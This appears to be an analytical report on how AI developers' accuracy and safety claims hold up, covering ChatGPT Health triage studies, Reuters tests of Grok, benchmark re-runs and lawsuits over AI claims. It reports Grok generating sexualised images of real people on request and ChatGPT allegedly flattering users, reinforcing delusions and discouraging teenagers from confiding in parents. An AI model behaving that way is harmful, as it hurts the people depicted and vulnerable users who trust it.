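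The 64 emergency replies came from only two medical situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each appeared with and without test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 replies and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. It never under-triaged in a separate set of 128 replies about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas. So the 52% comes mostly from one asthma case and would be misleading as an error rate for emergencies in general.

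That case is still troubling. The patient had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one reply, ChatGPT Health identified his carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then added that he was "still speaking in full sentences".

The study also found that reassurance from friends or family could influence the advice. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, 13% of replies changed level when such comments were included, compared with 3% without them. However, almost all changed replies stayed within the acceptable range, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care.

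### Whether the test format caused the errors

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, OpenAI also said it had designed the product for multi-turn conversations and that only a limited number of people had access to it.

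Researchers in Australia examined a similar objection in detail. The study's prompts required a single letter, told the model to use only the information given and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reported no outside funding. They put the original 60 case descriptions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. These are the under-triage rates for the emergency cases:

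| | Model answers with a letter | Model answers in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

The rate of missed emergencies depends heavily on the format, so no single figure, including 52%, can be taken as a model's true rate. The 50% figure also makes the models' written advice look less safe than it was. All the answers counted as under-triage in that cell advised the patient to be seen the same day, but the four-level scale has no same-day option, so the AI graders put them in C. Many also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high or the symptoms returned.

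But the results give little support to the idea that the multiple-choice format had made ChatGPT Health look worse than it was. On these emergency cases, models did better when they had to choose a letter. The opposite happened in an earlier experiment with a newly written asthma case, where three models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of replies when limited to a letter and in every reply when they could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had concluded from that experiment, in the first version of their paper, that the format "drives triage failure". After the larger experiment, they withdrew the general claim that natural conversation rescues performance and changed "not model capability" in their title to "not only model capability".

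The study that reported 17% used the API and did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in Australia, so its figure can't replace the original 52%. A fairer comparison uses the original study's data for the basic version of each emergency case, where ChatGPT Health got one of four wrong. Four cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely.

The more serious criticism concerns the asthma case. A physician who reviewed some of the answers did not agree that D was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences, although the original study's three physicians had agreed closely with one another. If C was also acceptable, most of the reported under-triage disappears.

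Neither study's testers answered questions from the models, so OpenAI's main objection remains untested. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's answers, which would let testers hold a longer conversation and still give every model the same information. OpenAI could also run such a test, and its reply to the study would have been stronger if it had included its own triage figure.

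### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In June 2026 OpenAI said that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also reported that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. As with the October figures, OpenAI's own monitors flagged the problems in traffic that only OpenAI sees, and the company did not give the rate before or after the fall.

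OpenAI released a redesigned version of ChatGPT's health feature to adults across the United States on 23 July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The new version uses GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a version that ran on a small GPT-5 model, so their January results may not apply to the new one. A lawsuit filed the day before the launch sought an order from a California court to halt the product until independent auditors could verify that it was safe, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026).

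One later study suggests that newer models miss fewer urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems, with 150 replies from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. In the high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. ChatGPT's 8% is four replies out of 50, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%. The cases also differ from those in the January study, so the fall from 52% can't be used to measure progress.

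### Sexualised images from Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often complied. The non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 Grok-generated images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire". About 2% of the people appeared to be minors. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations.

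On 14 January 2026, X announced two restrictions on Grok (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X said it had taken technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it had blocked users from generating such images through that account or "in Grok in X", but only where they are illegal.

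This was narrower than a promise that Grok would stop making sexualised images of real people. The first restriction covered the Grok account, which replies publicly to posts on X, but did not mention Grok's own app and website. X did not list the places where the second restriction applied. Journalists found on the day of the announcement that the Grok app still produced such images for a free account, according to an article reposted by TechYes. Elon Musk attributed the problems to users' requests and to "adversarial hacking" of prompts.

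*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) reports the most systematic test. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to make the images sexually provocative or humiliating. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the images to degrade the person.

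Reuters contacted the companies and tested Grok again on 27 and 28 January. Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%), down from 82%. The model may have changed, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if it had not. Reuters said it could not tell which explanation was right.

Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same numbers, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The restriction on the account therefore seems to have largely worked, but the reporters' results show that X had not extended it to the whole chatbot. The results may also contradict the second restriction, depending on which images are illegal where the reporters were, but Reuters did not give separate results for Britain and the United States. The reporters did not ask for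 full nudity or explicit sex acts.

Few users would have noticed these limits in X's wording. Officials in the Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks on Grok afterward, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, called the announcement a welcome development. The European Commission said only that it would assess the changes carefully, which looks like the better response in hindsight.

X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" without identifying an error in the findings. A technical limitation is unlikely to explain Grok's responses, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused all of the identical or nearly identical requests from Reuters.

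This claim was much easier to test than OpenAI's figures. X had said that it would prevent these images, so testers could simply request them and check the results, without traffic data or an estimate of how often people make such requests. Reuters could not estimate from 98 prompts how often ordinary users get these images, but it could show that the chatbot still made them readily.

Evidence from later in the year is less clear. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (June 2026) reported on a review of hundreds of public links on Grok's website. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. The pages did not show when users had created the images, so some may date from before January. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that xAI had failed to remove such images than that Grok was still generating them.

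xAI's owner now has a financial reason to take the problem seriously. In documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Two US state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over the images in November, as AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reported. The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. It had still not finished in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

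## Benchmark scores published by developers and re-run by others

Two projects have compared developers' benchmark scores with outsiders' re-runs of the same tests, and they disagree about how much developers overstate.

### Two estimates of the average gap

Epoch AI, which gets most of its funding from philanthropic grants and donations, ran GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers, all released between 2023 and 2025:

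| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. On average, reported scores were 0.7 points higher than Epoch AI's measurements. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral endorsed. Without that score, the average gap is 1.1 points, and six of the seven remaining developers reported higher scores than Epoch AI measured.

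The test could easily have missed a small bias. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a single gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 4 to 6 points. Even if every developer had overstated its score by 5 points, six of the eight would have passed. The average of the seven self-reported gaps is more informative. It is 1.1 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points if the errors are independent, so the true bias could be zero or 3 points. Reliably detecting a 1-point bias this way would take almost 60 models.

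Comparing the developers' and Epoch AI's results question by question would require fewer models. Most of the standard error reflects how a score might change with a different set of questions, but both used the same 198, so this comparison would remove that source of noise. Epoch AI would need the developers' individual answers to do it.

Epoch AI also left out a larger gap it had found, because it chose only one model per developer. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI measured 55%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in test settings but could not identify which ones.

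In *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow in the AI safety research programme SPAR, matched 194 pairs of scores in which a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The average bias was larger here, with developers' scores 5.0 points higher than outsiders' (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6 on SPAR's results page). The bias did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

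The project's website is inconsistent about this result. A caption on the methodology page, SPAR's *How We Built This*, describes a 0.2-point gap between two scores as "typical of the overall mean", which cannot be right if the mean is 5.0. The results page and Donahue's summary both give 5.0, so the caption is more likely to be wrong. It is also possible that most pairs have small gaps and a few very large ones raise the average, since the results page describes the distribution as skewed in that direction.

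Even if 5.0 is correct, developers did not necessarily inflate their scores by 5 points. Donahue's software used language models to decide whether two scores came from the same model and a comparable set-up. In his own audit, he listed 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. If the software wrongly matched a developer's score at the highest reasoning effort with an outsider's score at a lower one, the difference would look like exaggeration.

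Developers can also gain a few points by choosing favourable settings. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI reports that one open model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% when it varied the prompt and the randomness setting. Differences of that size could be chance, but a developer who publishes the highest result still benefits. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search. Most of the models had a published score above their own median across different prompts. According to the paper, this need not be deliberate, because a developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

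The two estimates are compatible if the bias is small on simple multiple-choice tests and larger on tests with more settings to choose. Donahue's pairs covered 15 benchmarks, while Epoch AI's covered only one. A customer could not have learned about the largest gaps from either average.

### When the released model is not the one tested

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which no rival had passed 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

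OpenAI's chief research officer had said that the 25% score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each problem. According to an article reposted by BusinessGhana, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model and that every version on sale used less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI said OpenAI might also have used a better *scaffold*, the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools and retries.

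The questions also differed. OpenAI probably used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. This difference can't explain the whole gap if the later set included the earlier one. A score of 10% on 290 problems means 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on them.

OpenAI had partly disclosed the difference, since its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. But its announcement emphasised a higher score that customers could not get from the product OpenAI later sold them.

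OpenAI had also paid for the test, commissioning 300 of the problems. Contributors complained that Epoch AI disclosed this only after the o3 announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had seen many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems private. The low score for the released o3 does not suggest that the funding influenced Epoch AI's measurement.

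In April 2025 Meta promoted the position of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The only difference in this case was the model version. Developers could not download the version that was ranked. People may vote for an answer because they like its tone or length, so a version tuned for conversation can rise in the ranking even if its answers are no more accurate.

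Accounts of Meta's response conflict. According to the article reposted by BusinessGhana, Meta admitted promoting scores from a different version. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) says that Meta denied boosting its scores in this way, but that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results. On GPQA Diamond, the released Maverick scored within 3 points of Meta's figure, so a correct score on one test doesn't guarantee a correct score on another.

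### When the scaffold makes the difference

On tests with multi-step tasks, the scaffold can matter as much as the model's version. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. A developer using its own scaffold and an outsider using a plain one can therefore publish very different scores that are both correct.

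The sample can differ on this test too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for o3 and o4-mini because of technical difficulties. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would still score 66.8% on all 500 if it failed all the missing ones, so the omission affects the score much less than the scaffold does.

A much larger scaffold effect appeared in September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions that measures how efficiently models play compared with people. In the same table, the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%.

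The two figures came from different scaffolds, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold, which gives every model the same simple interface, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features. With those features, Astra still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

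OpenAI had a good argument for using its own scaffold. It explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products keep the reasoning and summarise older material, so a score without these features may understate how well the model performs for customers.

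The argument applies equally to the models in the other columns. In July, OpenAI had found that the two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, listed at 30.2% in OpenAI's table, cleared every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. A footnote disclosed Astra's scaffold but not that Sol's score came from a different one. The fairer comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement. ARC Prize now publishes results with both scaffolds.

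### Scores that changed after publication

Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that several figures had changed within hours. The internal hallucination rate OpenAI listed for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The listed score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and a later copy of OpenAI's page shows 87.8% again.

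The FrontierMath changes look large partly because the test is small. This tier has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. A fall from 87.8% to 78% on the 41 private problems means four fewer correct answers.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said such late changes were not unusual. Not every change favoured OpenAI, since two Anthropic models' scores rose on a health benchmark. But according to the announcement, its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so they may not all come from one setting.

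Outsiders cannot re-run OpenAI's hallucination test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that Astra's system card does not even give the number of questions. On its own test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra, down from 92% for Sol. This 51% and OpenAI's 4.2% can both be correct, because the questions differ and Artificial Analysis leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Both tests suggest that the newer model hallucinates less.

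### When the outsider's score is wrong

A lower independent score can be less accurate than the developer's. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark's software stopped reading a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 put a line break in its reasoning before giving an answer, so the software recorded no answer. Fixing this and related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

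Such failures are easy to notice when a good model scores near zero, but smaller ones may be mistaken for exaggeration by the developer. Epoch AI found that an open model's score can depend on which company hosts it, because some hosts cut off long answers or return errors. Part of Donahue's 5-point gap could therefore come from outside testers recording scores that are too low.

Safeguards created another problem in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when the weaker model answered the refused questions, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The higher score measures the two models together, and the lower one is a poor measure of Fable 5's scientific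 knowledge. On Vals AI's overall index, the choice of scoring method changed the result by only 0.2 points.

ARC Prize declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days. ARC Prize's *Results* page includes Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so that obstacle was evidently temporary.

### Training on the test questions

If a model has memorised a benchmark's answers, an outsider who re-runs the benchmark will reproduce the developer's inflated score. Both will overestimate how well the model handles new questions.

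Testers can check for memorisation by writing new questions of the same difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reviews one such audit, in which models that were more likely to reproduce the public questions word for word tended to lose more points on the new ones. The correlation was modest (0.36), and many leading models showed little sign of memorisation. Applying an average correction to every model would therefore lower some scores too much and others too little.

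OpenAI ran a similar check on Astra, which had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from flaws published in the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it, and Sol's score fell from 78.5% on the original test to 5.5%. Re-running the original test would only have confirmed Astra's 100%. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop, though, because the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

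Developers can also search their training data for test questions. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how Amazon screened 9 million training examples. For mathematics and science tests, a search for shared eight-word phrases found 26 matches with test questions. A second search looked for text with similar meaning, and people who checked its results confirmed another 42 matches that the phrase search had missed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods together can't rule out leakage. The screening also covered only the data that Amazon added, not the data that the developer of the underlying GLM model had used.

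Keeping questions private gives better protection, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the foundation reports top scores only on its private and semi-private sets. Even then, developers can train on very similar questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a common suspicion that developers do this for SWE-bench, with effects much like memorisation.

Keeping benchmark questions secret can also prevent outside reviewers from finding mistakes in them. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems because of errors. OpenAI's 25% score for o3 and Epoch AI's 10% both predate that correction, and re-running the test did not fix the faults the two measurements shared.

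### Choosing which scores to publish

Re-running a benchmark can expose a lucky score, because the luck is unlikely to repeat, but it can't show that a developer published only favorable results. Suppose two models have the same average score across 20 benchmarks, and each leads by 3 points on ten of them. If one developer publishes only the ten its model wins, it can claim a 3-point lead, and re-runs of those ten will confirm it.

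Developers leave many scores unpublished. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark combinations. Artificial Analysis, which runs 14 benchmarks itself, covered 64.2%. Most of the missing scores probably have innocent explanations, since some benchmarks are specialised or newer than the models, but the gaps still leave developers a lot of room to choose which scores to publish.

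Developers can also choose how to present their competitors' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. Only eight re-ran the competing models under the same conditions, while 22 copied some or all of the competitors' scores from elsewhere. Eight of the 40 included a test by a third party.

An outsider who re-runs only the new model will not detect that the score it was compared with was unfairly low. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed a training method had improved models' reasoning. The claimed gains did not hold up, because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were well below those published elsewhere.

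A standard format that listed every test run and its settings would make developers' choices about them easier to see, but readers would still have to check headline claims against the results. OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" in its announcement. In the table on the same page, Astra scores 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's overall intelligence index, barely above Sol's 60.9 and below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.7.

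## Laws against unsupported accuracy claims

In the United States, a company must have evidence for a factual advertising claim before making it. This duty, called *substantiation*, comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. Under a policy dating from the 1980s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective claim about a product as implying that the advertiser has a reasonable basis for it. An advertiser with no such basis has misled its customers, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

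The evidence the FTC requires depends on the claim. A company that advertises that "tests show 98% accuracy" must have tests showing that result. If an advertisement doesn't mention particular evidence, the FTC considers how much harm a false claim could do, what the evidence would cost and how much evidence experts would think reasonable.

The rule suits AI claims well because a regulator can ask for the developer's evidence without repeating the measurement. Private plaintiffs usually lack this advantage. A competitor who sues over an advertisement under federal law generally has to prove that the advertisement is false or misleading, not just that the advertiser lacks evidence for it.

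### Workado's 98%

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI system had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

Workado had not built the model behind its detector, which CyberScoop reported came from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Workado's website said the detector was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays, but the FTC said it was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. The FTC added in its complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, that Workado had never tested whether the detector would achieve "the same accuracy rate" on the marketing and everyday text its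 customers submitted. That wording suggests that 98% may have been a genuine result for academic text, which Workado then advertised for every kind of text.

The FTC's announcement calls the 53% figure an accuracy rate, but Truth in Advertising and Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) describe it as the share of AI-generated text that the detector recognised. Truth in Advertising compared the result to a coin toss, which is fair only if the detector also mistook a lot of human writing for AI. If it flagged 53 of 100 AI-written texts and only 2 of 100 human ones, it would be right about 76% of the time, still far short of 98%, but a flag would be strong evidence of AI writing.

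The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may make claims about how well an AI content detector works only if they are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them, according to the FTC. The FTC has traditionally defined such evidence as tests or research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts. Workado must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC four annual compliance reports. The order imposed no fine, but breaking it could cost Workado more than $50,000 per violation.

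Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). No judge examined the 53% test or ruled on what evidence would have justified the 98% claim, such as how many and what kinds of texts Workado should have tested. The case shows other developers that they need to test a product on the material customers will use it for, but not how much testing is enough.

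### Pieces Technologies and 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. According to Healthcare Dive, it advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced that an investigation had found these metrics "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data.

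A severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 is very hard to establish. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support the claim, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one severe error. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough for such a check.

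The meaning of the claim also depends on whether Pieces calculated the rate per summary or per statement. If the rate was per summary, 5.4 million summaries would contain at most 54 severe hallucinations. If it was per statement, the limit would be 1,080, assuming 20 statements in each summary. A hospital would also need to know which errors Pieces counted as severe.

Texas's settlement with the healthcare AI firm Pieces requires the company either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The agreement lasts five years, though Texas can end it after one. It imposed no financial penalty, although the state's consumer law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

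Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. Texas had alleged only that the claims "may have" broken the law, as Troutman Pepper (2024) noted. Its announcement gave no competing error rate, so the public still doesn't know how accurate the advertised rate was. The FTC, by contrast, had a test result to compare with Workado's claim of 98% accuracy.

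The remedies also leave different gaps. Workado must hold evidence for its claims but doesn't have to publish it. Pieces must explain its metrics to customers, and if it does, it doesn't need an auditor to confirm them. A hospital or publisher choosing a product would want both an explanation of the metrics and the evidence behind them.

### Federal enforcement since 2024

The FTC has continued to act against false AI claims, but mainly those made by smaller companies. Before Workado, it had brought cases against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", and IntelliVision, which claimed that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The Workado case shows that this enforcement continued after the change of administration in January 2025. The commissioners approved the final order 3–0.

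In December 2025 the FTC also withdrew an earlier AI order, which had barred a company called Rytr from offering a tool for writing customer reviews on the theory that people could use it to deceive others. The FTC acted after President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The withdrawal doesn't directly weaken the rule applied to Workado, which concerns what a company says about its product rather than what customers might do with it. But it suggests that the FTC is now more cautious about AI cases that go beyond a company's own claims. In 2026 the most ambitious cases against a leading AI developer have come from the states.

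### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. It accused them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks to children and other users, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The alleged risks include self-harm, violence and addictive use. The state seeks damages, civil penalties and changes to the product. Courts applying Florida's consumer law must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, so the federal substantiation standard could matter in a state court too.

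Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona also alleged that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing information with their parents, Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

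OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", pointing to parental controls, break reminders and a version of the model for teenagers. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures describe typical users, while the suits are mainly about a vulnerable minority. The states could accept the figures and keep their case, because a product that is harmless for nearly everyone can still be dangerous for people in crisis.

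OpenAI's own measurements could help either side. In October 2025 it reported cutting undesired replies to users in distress by 65% to 80%, which is evidence that it was working on the problem, but also that the version it had offered until then gave many more such replies. A court may ask what OpenAI was telling the public about safety while it offered that version.

The cases are at an early stage. OpenAI moved Florida's suit to federal court because the suit refers to a federal law on children's privacy. A judge returned it to state court in September because the federal court lacked jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Some of the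 October suits also seek limits on self-improving models (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

These demands go well beyond the usual remedy of correcting or withdrawing a misleading advertisement. A judge could find that OpenAI misled consumers and still refuse to control how it develops models. The suits may also end in settlements, as the earlier cases did. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported in June that a group of states was investigating OpenAI. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state about harm to children. A settlement on that scale would change OpenAI's behaviour, but it could leave open whether calling ChatGPT "safe" was deceptive.

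### Google's defence in Munich

A company can also be liable for its AI system's output, regardless of what it has advertised. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a German publishing house's name and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's search box had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies, and its first source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

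The publisher and a related company complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A similar summary was still appearing on 10 February, and Google asked for more information on 24 February.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I granted most of the interim injunction that the two companies wanted, in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I (2026)). Google may not repeat the banned statements and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German courts had previously protected search engines from liability for the pages they list unless someone had told the search engine about an obvious violation. The Munich court held that this protection didn't apply because the summary was Google's own statement. Google's system had written it in its own words and added claims that none of the linked pages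 made.

At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to blindly trust AI-generated information and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that readers' ability to disprove a statement does not normally free its publisher from liability. German law already applies this principle when people read only a newspaper's front page. The court found nothing in the summary to suggest that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable and had to open every link.

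Google's defence fits poorly with its assurances in May 2024 that AI Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" and that it had built them to show only information backed up by top web results. Google blames people for relying on summaries that its assurances encourage them to trust. The summary in this case also lacked the support Google said it had designed the feature to provide. The defence and the assurances are still logically compatible, since a generally accurate tool can make mistakes that users should check for.

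Google said in June that it would appeal. According to The Star's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026), Google said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", and its view is that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews are accurate. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who treats the case as a measure of how often Google is wrong, but a weak one to the publishers, because a low error rate does not make a damaging falsehood about them lawful. An appeal court could still disagree about whether the summary was Google's own statement.

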